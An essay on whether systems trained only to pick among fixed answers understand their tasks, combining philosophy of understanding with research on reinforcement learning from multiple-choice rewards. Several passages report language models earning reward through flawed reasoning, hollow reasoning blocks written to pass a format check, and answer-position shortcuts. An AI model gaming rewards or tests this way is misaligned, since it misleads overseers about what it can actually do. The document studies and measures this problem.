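# Whether a system trained only to choose among given answers can be said to understand what it is doing

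## What option-selection training is, and what understanding would add

In option-selection training, an animal or a machine meets a situation, picks one response from a list the trainer has fixed, and gets feedback only on that choice. Psychologists have taught pigeons and other animals this way for most of a century, and engineers use it to teach programs to label photographs, play board games or answer examination questions. The results can be very good. Some people conclude from them that the pigeon or the program understands its task, while others conclude that it has just learned which responses are rewarded. The disagreement is hard to settle partly because "understands what it is doing" covers several different claims, and a system might meet one of them and fall well short of another.

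Option-selection training has three parts. The situation is what the system receives before it responds, such as a photograph or a written question. The menu is the list of responses it can choose from. The feedback is a reward, a penalty or a correction that depends only on which response it picks. A human pupil usually gets more, because a teacher also explains the answer, works through an example, or comments on how the pupil reached an answer.

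One example is a pigeon in a box with a screen and two keys. The screen shows a photograph of stained tissue, and the pigeon gets grain for pecking the left key if the tissue is malignant or the right key if it is benign. Real pigeons have learned to sort cancer images in much this way. A pigeon that pecks at random will be right about half the time. In general, the chance level, the score to expect from random picking, is 1/n for n equally likely options.

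An image classifier, a program that assigns photographs to categories, usually has more answers to choose from. It computes a score for each label from the pixels, then turns the scores into probabilities p₁, …, pₙ that add up to 1. If the right label is number y, the usual penalty is −log p_y, which gets smaller as the probability given to the right label rises. Training changes the program's internal settings to reduce the penalty. The derivative of the penalty with respect to the score for label i is pᵢ − 1 if i is the right label, and pᵢ if it is not. So each correction pushes the right score up and every other score down, by amounts that depend only on the probabilities and on which label was right. Features of the photograph, such as whiskers and ears, matter only through their effect on the scores.

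A language model, a program that computes likely continuations of a text, can be trained the same way. It receives a chemistry question with one right answer and three wrong ones, called distractors, marked A to D. The trainer adjusts the model until "C" becomes the likely continuation whenever C is right. The model has all four answers in its input and never has to write any chemistry. Game-playing programs also fit the definition, although their legal moves change from turn to turn and the feedback may not come until the game is over.

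Feedback of this kind carries little information. Telling a learner which of n equally likely options was right conveys log₂ n bits, which is one bit for two keys and two bits for four letters. This limits what the trainer tells the system, but not what the system can extract from the situations themselves, which may be photographs with millions of pixels. The small amount of information in the feedback therefore does not by itself show that the system learns little.

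### What the system learned beforehand

A classifier that starts from random settings has had only its selection training. A pigeon also has evolved eyes and a life outside the box, though nothing in that life concerned tumours. The language model had much broader training on text before anyone tuned it on answer letters. In that first stage, called pretraining, it learned to predict the next word or piece of a word across a vast body of writing. The tuning on letters is fine-tuning, a later and narrower training on chosen examples. By then the model may already have learned a good deal about acids and bases, and fine-tuning may only have taught it to express what it had learned as a letter.

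Pretraining also formally fits the definition of option-selection training. The situation is the text so far, the options are a vocabulary of perhaps a hundred thousand word pieces, and the penalty is the same −log p_y. To exclude pretraining, the definition must require each option to be a whole response to the task, like "malignant", which the classifier can only pick. Word pieces don't meet this requirement because they are parts that a model can combine into explanations, objections and mistakes that no trainer listed.

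The leading AI systems of 2026 were all pretrained on text, so a finding that a classifier trained only to select answers does not understand tumours would not carry over to them. Good evidence that one of these systems understands something would also not count as evidence that selection training produces understanding, because the understanding may have come from pretraining.

### Drill, training and going on

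Philosophers discussed this kind of learner before the machines existed. Gilbert Ryle's *The Concept of Mind* (1949) distinguishes two ways of teaching a skill. Drill repeats an action until the response is automatic, which is how recruits learn to slope arms and children learn the multiplication table. Training, in Ryle's sense, includes plenty of drill but adds criticism and example, which engage the pupil's own judgement. Soldiers learn to shoot well or read a map this way. In a mere habit each performance copies the last, while in an intelligent practice each performance changes later ones.

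The distinction matters because the product can look the same either way. A well-drilled circus seal does its tricks flawlessly and a good clock keeps time, but nobody calls either intelligent. Of two boys who give the same right answer to a multiplication problem, one may be working it out while the other recites it with his mind elsewhere. Ryle looked for the difference in the wider range of what each can do, rather than in a hidden extra act in the first boy's head. We cannot tell from one bull's eye whether a soldier was skilled or lucky. There is better evidence if he hits it again, or comes close, when the wind rises and the target moves, and if he can tell the man beside him what to allow for. A modest number of such varied performances is enough to settle the matter beyond reasonable doubt, though no single one is.

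Ryle's own examples make it hard to classify option-selection training simply as drill. He describes a boy who learns chess without ever hearing the rules, by watching other players and noticing which of his own moves they allow and which they reject. This is close to getting feedback on choices from a menu, though the boy also learns by observation. Ryle says the boy knows how to play, even if he cannot state the rules, provided that he makes permitted moves, avoids forbidden ones and protests when his opponent breaks a rule. The protest is important because it was never one of the moves he was choosing among.

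Continued learning, another of Ryle's marks of intelligence, looks more like a usual sign of understanding than a condition of it. If it were a condition, a classifier would fail as soon as its engineers froze its settings, while a pigeon would pass for as long as it lived. But a pathologist who lost the ability to form new memories could still read a slide with understanding.

In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Ludwig Wittgenstein examines understanding through the ability to continue a series, whereas Ryle looks to varied circumstances. A teacher gets a pupil to write out the numbers from 0 to 9 and then carry on through the tens. The pupil may or may not reach a point where he continues independently, and Wittgenstein says nobody can state how far he must get before he counts as having mastered the system. In another example, one person writes 1, 5, 11, 19, 29, and another, watching,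 suddenly says that he can go on. He may have thought of the formula n² + n − 1, or noticed that the differences run 4, 6, 8, 10, or simply written 41 without any particular thought. None of these events is the understanding, and the formula, for example, could occur to him without his understanding it.

Ginsborg, in *Wittgenstein on Going On*, retells Wittgenstein's case of a pupil who has learned to add two, does it correctly up to 1000, and then writes 1004, 1008, 1012. When the teacher objects, the pupil says he was going on in the same way. Every number he wrote up to 1000 fits both "add two" and "add two up to 1000, then add four". Any finite record of right picks likewise fits more than one rule. Ten thousand correct pecks fit "left for malignant", but they also fit any other rule that gives the same answers on those ten thousand slides. More slides of the same sort will rule out some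 of these rivals but not all of them, and the informative slides are those on which the rival rules give different answers.

Wittgenstein also imagines creatures that people train as reading machines, to turn written marks into sounds. When an untrained pupil happens to make the right sound, a bystander thinks he is reading, but the teacher disagrees. Later the pupil gets word after word right, and the teacher agrees that he can read. On Wittgenstein's account, it makes no sense here to ask which word he read first, because what changed was his behaviour over a stretch of words. The same applies to asking on which trial a pigeon first understood its task.

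### Knowing what follows

In *Semantic Inferentialism and Logical Expressivism*, Robert Brandom argues that a system can keep responding correctly without grasping a concept. He compares a parrot that says "That's red" whenever it sees something red with a thermostat that switches on the furnace at 60 degrees. Both sort their surroundings reliably, but so does a lump of iron, which rusts in some places and not in others. Following Wilfrid Sellars, Brandom holds that the parrot lacks the concept of red because it does not treat "That's red" as ruling out "That's green", following from "That's scarlet", or implying that the thing has a colour. On this view, grasping a concept means having practical command of what it follows from and what follows from it, so nobody can have just one concept.

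Selection training can give a false appearance of one of these connections. The box allows a pigeon to peck only the left key or the right key, so the bird may seem to treat "malignant" and "benign" as incompatible. It would still peck only one key if the two stood for "malignant" and "purple", which are compatible.

The same objection applies to claims scientists have made about pigeons. Nelson (2019), in *What Frege asked Alex the parrot*, describes experiments from the 1970s in which pigeons learned to tell photographs with trees in them from photographs without. Some people took this as evidence that the birds had the concept of a tree. Colin Allen and Marc Hauser replied that sorting is not enough, since someone could learn to pick distributors out of a heap of car engine parts by their shape and still lack the concept of a distributor.

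Nelson argues that one parrot met Brandom's standard. Alex, an African grey who worked with Irene Pepperberg for thirty years, could answer the question "how many?". Following the logician Gottlob Frege, Nelson points out that the question is always "how many of what?", so a right answer depends on connecting a number with the category to be counted. A critic might say that Alex had too few such connections to meet the standard, or that he was picking up hints from his handlers, like the horse Clever Hans, who seemed to do arithmetic. Nelson replies by citing further experiments on whether Alex could comprehend number words as well as produce them, and Pepperberg's controls against cueing. The case for Alex is respectable, but we can learn little from it about option-selection training, because Alex did more than choose among given answers. He watched two people question and correct each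 other over objects he wanted, took turns in the exchange, heard words inside whole sentences, and spoke his answers. If anything, his history supports the suspicion that a richer kind of teaching matters.

Brandom's account concerns having a concept. People often want more than that from a medical reader or an examinee: they want it to understand why the answer is right. Here knowledge and understanding can come apart. In a case from the philosopher Duncan Pritchard, a child learns from an adult that faulty wiring burned the house down. The child then knows why the house burned down but, having no idea how wiring could start a fire, does not understand why. Alison Hills, in *Understanding Why* (2016), spells out the difference as a set of abilities. Suppose that a piece of tissue is malignant because its cells have broken into the tissue around them. Someone who understands why it is malignant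 can, to some extent:

- follow another person's explanation of why it is malignant;
- give the explanation in their own words;
- conclude from the invading cells that the tissue is malignant;
- draw the corresponding conclusion in a similar case where the details differ;
- pick out the invading cells as the reason, on hearing that the tissue is malignant;
- find the right reason in the similar case too.

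Selection training exercises at most the step from the evidence to the conclusion, and only if the system is responding to the invading cells rather than, say, the shade of the stain. A tester could check several of the other abilities with multiple-choice questions, for instance by showing the verdict and offering four possible reasons. Following and giving explanations is harder to test this way, and it raises a problem of fairness, since a creature without language might conceivably understand something and be unable to put it into words. A pigeon's silence is therefore no evidence either way, and any judgment about whether it understands has to rest more on the remaining abilities.

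### One peck under several descriptions

So far the question has been what a system grasps about tissue, colours or numbers, but "understands what it is doing" is also about the system's own actions. Elizabeth Anscombe argued in *Intention* (1957) that a single action has many true descriptions, and that the agent may know of it under some of them and not others. In her example, quoted in the blog post *Actions* (2011), a man sawing a plank is also sawing oak, sawing one of Smith's planks and making a squeaky noise. He may know that he is sawing a plank but not that it is Smith's.

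Anscombe connects this with the question "Why?". In her best-known case, a man works a pump handle. As the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* entry presents it, he is moving his arm because he is pumping water, and he is pumping water because he is refilling a house's supply. Each answer redescribes the same movement. If he says instead that he did not know he was doing that, the question no longer applies to the action under that description. The water in the full story is poisoned, and Anscombe also considers a pumper who knows this but says he did not care and was only doing his job. He knows he is poisoning the household even if he denies aiming at it, so a person can know what he is doing without intending it.

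The pigeon's peck also has a series of descriptions, all of which can be true at once. The bird is moving its head, pressing the left key, getting grain, and calling the tissue malignant. If a hospital relied on the bird, it might also be sending a patient to surgery. The bird quite plausibly acts for the sake of the grain and in some sense knows that it is pressing the key, and Anscombe discusses intention in animals. But "calling the tissue malignant" is true because the experimenters assigned that verdict to the left key. They could reassign the key overnight to mean "contains purple" for the same set of slides, and if the two verdicts agreed on every slide, nothing would change for the bird.

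People who say that a system "knows what it is doing" often slide from a thin description of its behavior to a rich one. This is easy to do with language models. When a model outputs the letter C, someone may describe it as choosing C, answering a chemistry question, or judging that a reaction gives off heat.

### Four claims of rising strength

These ideas give four levels, each a separate claim with its own evidence. The examples in the table all use the pigeon and the slides.

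| Level | What the claim comes to | What would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Discriminating inputs | The bird responds differently to malignant and benign slides | A score reliably above chance |
| Following the task | It chooses by the information that the task is about | Choices that change when that information changes, and fall to chance when it is gone |
| Grasping the subject matter | It has some command of what malignancy follows from and leads to | Success on related questions that nobody trained |
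| Knowing what one is doing | It has the information that it is calling tissue malignant, and on what grounds | Correct self-report, or some equivalent in behaviour, that matches how it really chooses |

Discriminating between inputs is a weak test of understanding. A lookup table, which stores a response for each listed input and computes nothing further, would pass it on any slides in its list. Success on new slides rules out a lookup table but leaves many other explanations. For example, the system may be using a shortcut, a regularity that gives the right choice in the training material without the ability the task was meant to require.

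Following the task is meant to exclude shortcuts. In *Machine Reading, Fast and Slow*, Ray Choudhury, Rogers and Augenstein (2022) set conditions for programs that answer questions about a text, and these also apply well here. The program has to get the answer right, rely mostly on information that a competent person would find relevant, and keep doing so in changed conditions that would not trouble a person. In their example, a passage says that Leo Strauss was born in Germany and wrote a book on Machiavelli. Asked where the book's author was born, a program could work out who "he" refers to, or it could look for a place name near the word "born", which gives the same answer here but a wrong one elsewhere. They sensibly allow for valid patterns that people have not yet noticed, such as an unknown interaction between drugs. An input-removal test, which deletes information needed for the task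 and checks whether the score drops to chance, is directly relevant to this level. If the score stays high after the passage is removed, the program was not getting its answers by reading the passage.

A system can do a task correctly without understanding it. In *Meaning and understanding in large language models*, Vladimír Havlík (2023) imagines a program that has to produce a picture of a "red circle on the sea". It has three colours, three shapes and three backgrounds to choose from, which makes 27 possible pictures, and it always picks the right one. Havlík's intuition is that the program does not understand the words, because it only needs to compare the request with the available values. That seems right for this program, which follows a procedure somebody wrote in advance. But choosing from a fixed list does not in itself rule out understanding. A pathologist who ticks "malignant"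 on a form also picks from a list, and her understanding shows in what else she could do with the verdict.

To test whether a system grasps the subject matter, then, a tester has to look beyond its choices among the given answers and specify in advance what it should understand. In *To Test Machine Comprehension, Start by Defining Comprehension*, Dunietz, Burnham and colleagues (2020) complain that designers of reading tests tend to collect questions that look hard without first deciding what a reader should learn from the text. For short stories, they propose four kinds of content: where things are, what happens in what order, what causes what, and why the characters act. For example, if a dog called Rover runs out into the rain and straight back in, a reader should be able to say that Rover would have got wet outside and didn't want to. They also note that the answer options in multiple-choice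 tests give hints. An equivalent list for tumours would include what the cells are doing, what may happen to the patient, and what would make the diagnosis wrong. The relevant evidence is transfer, which means success on tasks that require the same knowledge but were not part of the training.

To know what it is doing, a system needs all this and some knowledge of itself. Suppose a program reports, correctly, that it chooses "malignant" whenever a slide is dark purple. It knows something about its own conduct, but its description doesn't mention tumours. To reach the top level, it would have to know that its choice is a judgement about tissue. Its report would also have to accurately describe how it chooses, and a fluent account that somebody trained into it separately would not count.

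Each of the four comes in degrees. Ray Choudhury and colleagues observe that teachers routinely speak of partial understanding, and a system might grasp a few consequences of malignancy and miss the rest. Evidence for a lower level should not be treated as evidence for a higher one just because the same verb describes both.

### Understanding and consciousness

The levels don't cover feeling or experience, which people confuse with understanding often enough to cause quarrels. In 2022 Brett Kagan and colleagues published *In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience when embodied in a simulated game-world* in the journal *Neuron*. Their system, DishBrain, was a layer of living human or mouse neurons growing on a chip full of electrodes. Some electrodes delivered pulses that encoded the position of the ball in the video game Pong, and the activity of other regions of the culture moved the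 paddle up or down. The neurons received predictable stimulation after a hit and unpredictable stimulation after a miss. Within about five minutes of play, the cultures were keeping up longer rallies than the controls. This is close to option-selection training because there are two directions to choose from and the feedback depends on whether the paddle ended up in the right place.

The word "sentience" caused a dispute because most readers take it to mean the capacity to feel, whereas Kagan's group had defined it as responsiveness to sensory impressions through adaptive internal processes, a much weaker property. In 2023 Fuat Balcı and other neuroscientists objected in the same journal that the experiment did not support claims of sentience or intelligence, and Kagan's group replied with a piece whose title referred to the semantics of sentience. The objectors had the stronger case on the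 choice of word, since redefining a common word does not change its usual meaning. The finding about learning does not depend on this dispute. Under the group's definition, DishBrain's sentience amounts to discriminating inputs and adapting to feedback, and its longer rallies are hardly evidence that it could feel. Neither definition would make it true that the neurons understood Pong, in the sense of grasping that there was a ball or a game.

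Philosophers' usage adds to the confusion. Brandom, as Nelson reports, reserves "sentient" for creatures that show mere irritability or arousal and contrasts them with "sapient" creatures, which have understanding. In this usage, parrots are sentient even if they lack concepts. A creature might therefore feel hunger and fright without understanding anything about the task in front of it.

It is more contested whether the reverse holds, that something could understand without being conscious. Havlík cites Anders Søgaard, who argues that it could because people often understand language without being conscious of doing so. This is suggestive but not proof, because those people are still conscious beings. *Philosophical Investigations* gives a better reason not to judge understanding by an accompanying feeling. Wittgenstein imagines a fluent reader who takes a drug and then reads out a text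 he has never seen, with the sensation of reciting something he knows by heart. It would be odd to conclude from that sensation that he was not reading. John Searle and Ned Block would still say that no amount of correct performance guarantees real understanding. But the feeling of understanding doesn't guarantee it either, since people can feel sure of a proof and then fail to write it down.

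## Checking what the training rewarded

The simplest reward for option-selection training is r = 1 if the chosen option is correct and r = 0 if it is not. Engineers use this reward to train language models by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries responses and the training makes the rewarded ones more likely. When a program can check the answers, engineers call the method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. The model usually writes some reasoning c before it makes its choice a, but the reward depends only on a.

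A policy is the rule a system uses to choose answers. Any two policies that make the same choices on the training questions earn the same reward. If the longest option is always right in a set of chemistry questions, a chemist would get full marks, but so would a program that picks the longest option or a lookup table that contains the answer key. The reward is lower for the many policies that choose worse, but it is the same for these three. Which one a system ends up with depends on what it could do before training and which policy is easiest to reach from there.

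*ContextRL* (2026) gives a real example from a physics problem about two pairs of magnets. The model chose the right option after misreading the first pair, in which two south poles faced each other, as attracting. Rewarding only the choice would have reinforced the physics error along with the answer.

Training can reward unsound reasoning because of how it assigns credit. In one common method, the model answers each question several times, and the trainer subtracts the group's average reward from the reward for each answer. Suppose a model answers eight times and gets four right, two by sound reasoning and two by luck. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0, the average is 0.5, so each right answer counts as +0.5 and each wrong one as −0.5. The training raises the probability of everything in the four right outputs, including the unsound reasoning in two of them. If all eight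 answers are right, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

*Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) conjectures that models sometimes search for an answer instead of deriving it because of what training rewards. Guessing and then checking always earns at least as much reward as giving up, and "nothing in the objective distinguishes a derived success from a searched one". No training experiment has yet tested the conjecture.

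Written reasoning can also disappear. Tarek and Beheshti (2025), in *Reward Hacking Mitigation using Verifiable Composite Rewards*, describe models instructed to reason inside a marked block before answering a medical question. In the block, one model wrote only that the best treatment was ketotifen eye drops, then gave the matching letter. Tarek and Beheshti subtract a penalty from the reward when the text in the block resembles stock phrases such as "the correct answer is", and another when the model writes too much before the block. These penalties can catch missing or misplaced reasoning, but a model could avoid both by writing tidy reasoning that is wrong.

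### Where unearned rewards come from

Guo, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR*, divide the probability of a reward into two parts:

P(reward) = P(right pick | valid reasoning) × P(valid reasoning) + P(right pick | flawed reasoning) × P(flawed reasoning)

They call the second part spurious reward. It is the probability that the model reasons badly and gets paid anyway. They then model how often flawed reasoning leads to the right pick:

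P(right pick | flawed reasoning) = (1 − λ)s + λ/n

Here n is the number of options, and λ, from 0 to 1, is the weight of pure guessing, which succeeds with probability 1/n. The remaining weight, 1 − λ, is for picks that follow some systematic preference, and s is the probability that this preference favours the right option despite the flawed reasoning. Weak distractors make s high, because a model that can't identify the right treatment may still rule out the other three as absurd. A strong distractor lowers s, because it fits a mistake the model is likely to make. Elimination is sometimes legitimate, since knowing why three treatments would harm the patient is part of medicine.

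Suppose, as an invented example, that a model reasons validly in 40% of cases and is always rewarded when it does, and that λ = 0.5, s = 0.6 and n = 4. Flawed reasoning then leads to the right pick with probability 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5/4 = 0.425. Since the model's reasoning is flawed in the other 60% of cases, spurious reward is 0.6 × 0.425 = 0.255. Total reward is 0.4 + 0.255 = 0.655, so about 39% of the rewards are spurious. The table changes only the set of answers offered.

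| Menu (invented figures) | Right pick given flawed reasoning | Total reward | Share of rewards that are spurious |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 options, weak distractors (s = 0.6) | 0.425 | 0.655 | 39% |
| 10 options, weak distractors (s = 0.6) | 0.350 | 0.610 | 34% |
| 2 options, strong distractor (s = 0.1) | 0.300 | 0.580 | 31% |
| 4 options, strong distractors (s = 0.1) | 0.175 | 0.505 | 21% |

The model reasons equally well in all four rows, but its score drops from 0.655 to 0.505 as the answer options improve. On these figures, two options with a strong distractor also produce a smaller share of spurious rewards than ten options with weak distractors.

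*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) argues that rewarding a model for correct answers tends to strengthen correct reasoning. If so, a training signal with 39% spurious rewards need not teach bad reasoning. The paper contrasts language models with Go programs, for which every legal move is a valid action. A language model can reach the right answer through wrong reasoning, but pretraining has given it enough knowledge to reason correctly some of the time, and the training can build on that.

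In the invented figures, valid reasoning always gets a reward of 1, while flawed reasoning gets 0.425 on average. The overall average is 0.655, so valid reasoning is 0.345 above it and flawed reasoning is 0.23 below. Training therefore favours valid reasoning on the whole, even though it rewards many individual mistakes. Strong distractors widen the gap between the two average rewards. But if a shortcut gives the right pick every time (λ = 0 and s = 1), the gap is zero and training doesn't favour valid reasoning. Adding more options then helps only if they make the shortcut fail.

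Experiments suggest the tendency is real but unreliable. In *Prioritizing the Best* (2026), rewarding only the answers led a model that works with images to answer correctly more often. The share of answers that were both correct and supported by the reasoning did not change, ending at 47.4%. A reward that also ranked the correct attempts by their reasoning raised that share to 54.7%.

In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model on 40 kinds of puzzle. They cut the model's reasoning short at each point and measured how much this changed the probability of its final answer. On 19 of the 40 kinds, the reasoning came to matter less during training, although accuracy generally improved. It reliably came to matter more only on puzzles where accuracy rose by over 50 points. Where the reasoning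 mattered little, models trained to answer directly did about as well, which suggests that those puzzles didn't need written reasoning. Adding a reward for reasoning that affected the answer made the reasoning matter more without reducing accuracy.

### Changing the number and quality of the options

Guo and colleagues tested their two factors on MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions that mostly have ten options. They took 8,004 ten-option questions for training and 1,413 for testing, and made versions with two, four, six, eight and ten options by keeping the right answer and choosing wrong answers at random. They trained two fairly small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2-7B, separately on each version and tested each trained model on all five. They also ran a shorter comparison with a larger model, Qwen2.5-14B. The table gives the percentage of right answers for two and ten options.

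| Model | Training | Test with 2 options | Test with 10 options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2 options | 80.3 | 52.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10 options | 77.0 | 58.6 |
| Qwen2-7B | 2 options | 77.6 | 46.7 |
| Qwen2-7B | 10 options | 68.7 | 50.1 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | none | 81.9 | 62.6 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 2 options | 86.1 | 62.9 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 10 options | 83.8 | 67.9 |

Each model did better when the test had as many options as the training. The figures for Qwen2.5-14B are the most informative because they include its score before this training. Training with two options raised its two-option score by more than four points but its ten-option score by only 0.3, although the questions were the same. If the training had mainly taught it the subjects, the ten-option score should have risen more. The smaller models had learned, among other things, which letters to use. When the right answers were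 spread evenly over A to J, the models trained on two options still picked A and B too often.

A stronger model judged a sample of responses, and people checked its judgments. The rate of spurious rewards fell from 24.1% with two options to 9.5% with ten. Yet Qwen2-7B's average over the five tests was almost the same, at 58.9% after training with two options and 58.8% with ten. A large cut in spurious rewards therefore doesn't guarantee that the model learns more.

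To study distractor strength, the group had a model answer each question eight times and counted how often it chose each distractor. They then built two-option questions with the distractor it chose most often (the strongest), the one it chose least often (the weakest) or a random one. On the ten-option test, Llama-3.1-8B scored 49.4% after training with the weakest distractors, 52.4% with random ones and 53.2% with the strongest. Qwen2-7B scored 39.9%, 46.7% and 47.0%, respectively. Weak distractors clearly lowered scores, but picking the strongest added less than a point over picking at random. With weak distractors, the models soon got many questions right on every attempt and could learn nothing more from them. Their written reasoning also got shorter.

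Anyone judging a system trained this way should ask to see the wrong options as well as the questions. A system "trained on ten thousand medical questions" may have had to make a diagnosis to answer each one, or it may only have had to discard three silly answers.

### Keeping the menu or throwing it away

Many developers prefer not to train on multiple-choice questions. Guo and colleagues report that the teams behind Kimi k1.5 and Seed-Thinking-v1.5, two language models, either discarded such questions or turned them into open ones. *UloRL* (2025) describes converting multiple-choice and true-or-false questions into short-answer ones, so that the model can't guess the answer "without understanding the problem". *FEVO* (2025), on a model for finance, gives a similar reason and adds that the options of one question can supply several open questions.

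An experiment with recordings supports their worry. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *What Does LALM Post-training Learn?*, used multiple-choice questions about audio clips to train models that take in both sound and text. Their best result was a gain of 14.8 points on a listening test, from 45.2% to 60.0%. When they replaced the test recordings with silence, the trained model still beat the untrained one by 11.2 points. When they restored the sound and removed the options, the gain shrank to 2.3 points. Part of the improvement came from learning to pick one of the given options, since the share of answers that weren't among them fell from 17.2% to 7.6%. Even a model trained only on silence gained 7.6 points on the real recordings.

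Chen and colleagues then removed the options from the training as well. The gain on open questions was 2.0 points, no better than after multiple-choice training. So removing the options eliminated most of the misleading improvement but did not teach the model to listen. These were short training runs on small models, and a longer run might have done better.

Converting questions to free-answer form creates other problems. "Which of the following is true?" cannot be answered without its options, and *Beyond Multiple Choice* (2026) describes a filter that removes such questions. Rewriting a question can change its meaning, and a judge must decide whether a free answer matches the official one. Guo and colleagues add that conversion discards the wrong options, which experts often wrote to catch particular mistakes.

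Their alternative is to improve the distractors. A model proposes new wrong options, and they keep an option only if the model in training sometimes chooses it. A separate check rejects any proposal that means the same as the right answer, such as "thiamine" for "vitamin B1". After seven rounds on medical exam questions, they compared the result with ordinary multiple-choice training and with three ways of converting the questions. The table shows average scores over five medical tests.

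| Training | Qwen2-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39.4 | 48.6 |
| Original options | 40.9 | 49.5 |
| Best of three conversions to open questions | 40.9 | 50.9 |
| Improved distractors | 42.6 | 51.9 |

Better distractors added 1.7 and 2.5 points to what ordinary multiple-choice training achieved, and they also beat conversion. However, four of the five tests were multiple-choice, which favours a model that has practised choosing among given answers. On the fifth, which asks for short answers, Qwen2-7B did best with the improved distractors, while Llama-3.1-8B ended slightly below its untrained score. The results are reasonable evidence for writing better distractors, but they only weakly support the claim that the benefits carry over to tasks where no answers are given.

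*Golden Goose* (Lu, Acuna and colleagues, 2026) tested that more directly, with over 700,000 multiple-choice tasks made from textbooks, mathematics forums and programming problems. Each task hid a few steps of an explanation and asked the model to pick them from a list. In one, ammonia solution is added to copper sulphate, and the model must pick the reaction that releases hydroxide ions from several similar equations. With three options, the model tended to look for flaws in the wrong ones, which was harder to do with nine. Asking for the missing steps without giving any options worked badly, because the model never solved more than 83% of the mathematics tasks in any of its attempts, and so had nothing to learn from on those tasks.

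Lu and colleagues added these tasks to the training of a model that had stopped improving. Its average score on 15 tests, most of them not multiple-choice, rose by 2.27 points, while more training on the old material lowered it by 0.79. Training on multiple-choice tasks can therefore help a model produce its own answers, but the format itself may not have caused the gain, since the tasks also introduced new material and the model trained on them for longer.

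In *Extending RLVR to Open-Ended Tasks via Verifiable Multiple-Choice Reformulation*, Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2025) showed a model a request with two replies and rewarded it for picking the better one. On seven tests of conversation, creative writing and following instructions, the larger of their two main models scored an average of 3.29 points higher than versions trained with a conventional reward, in which a separate model rates replies. But training on picks alone had made the replies much shorter, because the reward did not depend on length, so the researchers mixed in a little of the conventional reward. The final result therefore did not come from selection alone.

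### What a fixed menu leaves open

A system that can only choose among given answers can still learn a great deal. A chess engine only picks from the legal moves, often about thirty, yet the best engines play far better than any human. A language model writes by picking one word piece after another from a fixed vocabulary, and it can express almost anything this way. Even with only two options, twenty picks can distinguish 2²⁰ messages, just over a million, and a long enough series can spell out any book.

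Allowing a system only one pick per question limits what it can express, but not how hard it can be to pick correctly. Suppose a pigeon pecks a left or right key once for each slide, and each slide shows ten squares that are either black or white. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 such pictures and 2¹⁰²⁴ ways to assign them to the two keys, which is a number with 309 digits. Some of these sorting rules are simple, such as "left if the first square is black", while others have no description much shorter than the full list of pictures and keys.

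What a system must learn therefore depends mostly on the situations it is trained on. Suppose a system has to say, for any chess position, whether White can force a win. The only possible answers are "yes" and "no", yet getting every new position right would take better chess than anyone now plays. But the system could do quite well on positions from ordinary games between beginners by counting the pieces. A trainer who wants it to learn more than counting has to include plenty of positions in which the side with fewer pieces wins.

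## Working out what a high score shows

Nobody could tell from a chess program's score on beginners' games that it only counts the pieces. Someone judging whether a language model understands chemistry has the same problem when the model gets 70% on a four-option test. They can correct the score for guessing, then test the model with the question hidden, and then without the options. Deciding how far the results should change their verdict is harder.

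### Correcting for guessing

Suppose that a system knows a share k of the answers, gets all of those right, and picks at random on the rest. With n options, its expected score is

score = k + (1 − k)/n

Solving for k gives

k = (score − 1/n) / (1 − 1/n)

A score of 70% on four options therefore corresponds to a known share of (0.70 − 0.25)/0.75 = 60%. With two options the same score would correspond to 40%, and with ten to about 67%. On a test of 100 questions, chance variation makes the 60% figure uncertain by about 12 points either way. Some examiners build the correction into the marking by taking off 1/(n − 1) of a mark for each wrong answer. A random guess then gains nothing on average, and the final mark is exactly k.

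Ren, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *ArchitectureIQ*, checked how well the formula describes current language models. They gave each model a dataset and several recipes for training a neural network on it, and the model had to pick the recipe that would work best. As they varied the number of recipes from two to ten, the accuracy of all four models they tested followed the formula closely. The best models in the main test got about 76% with three recipes, or 64% after correcting for guessing.

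Another of their experiments suggests that the known share of 64% does not reflect knowledge of which recipe suits which data. They made pairs of questions with the same recipes but different data. When the same recipe was best for both sets of data, the models were right 81–95% of the time. When the change of data changed the best recipe, accuracy fell to 46–50%. A system that ignored the data and chose the same recipe for both could get at most half of these questions right, and the models did about as well. They switched recipes on only 6–23% of the pairs. The formula had removed the effect of random guessing, but it could not show what the remaining right answers depended on.

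The formula also assumes that a system either knows an answer or has no idea. A student who can always rule out two of the four options, and then guesses, will score 50%. The formula gives a known share of 33%, although the student doesn't fully know any of the answers.

The formula fails more badly when something other than knowledge of the subject reveals the answer. Nowak, Cadet and Chin (2026), in *ABCD*, made 1,000 questions out of random words, each with four options that were also random words, and marked an arbitrary option as right. No knowledge could help with these questions, so a model should score about 25%. But each model first saw five solved examples, and in some runs the right answer was in the same position in every example and in the test question. Some models used this pattern and scored above 95%, which the formula would convert to a known share of over 93%. The researchers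 then replaced the option letters with identical dashes and had the models write out the whole answer. Scores dropped sharply, in several cases to nearly 25%.

### Hiding the question

A more direct check is to show the system only the options. If it still scores well above chance, the options themselves contain clues. Researchers have run similar tests, removing parts of the input, on Centaur, a language model that predicts people's choices in psychology experiments.

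Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024), in *Artifacts or Abduction*, gave four language models the answer choices from three sets of questions, without the questions themselves. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and question set, the models beat the majority baseline, which is the score from always choosing the answer that is most often right. The largest margin was 33 percentage points. Memorisation alone did not seem to explain these results.

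In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model to pick the right option without seeing the question. The table gives its scores on new items, with the correction for guessing added.

| Test | Options | Score from options alone | Corrected for guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA v2 (common false beliefs) | 2 | 83% | 66% |
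| MMLU (exam questions) | 4 | 39% | 19% |
| MMLU-Pro (harder version of MMLU) | 10 | 41% | 34% |
| SuperGPQA (graduate-level questions) | 10 | 34% | 27% |
| MMMU-Pro (questions about images) | 10 | 51% | 46% |

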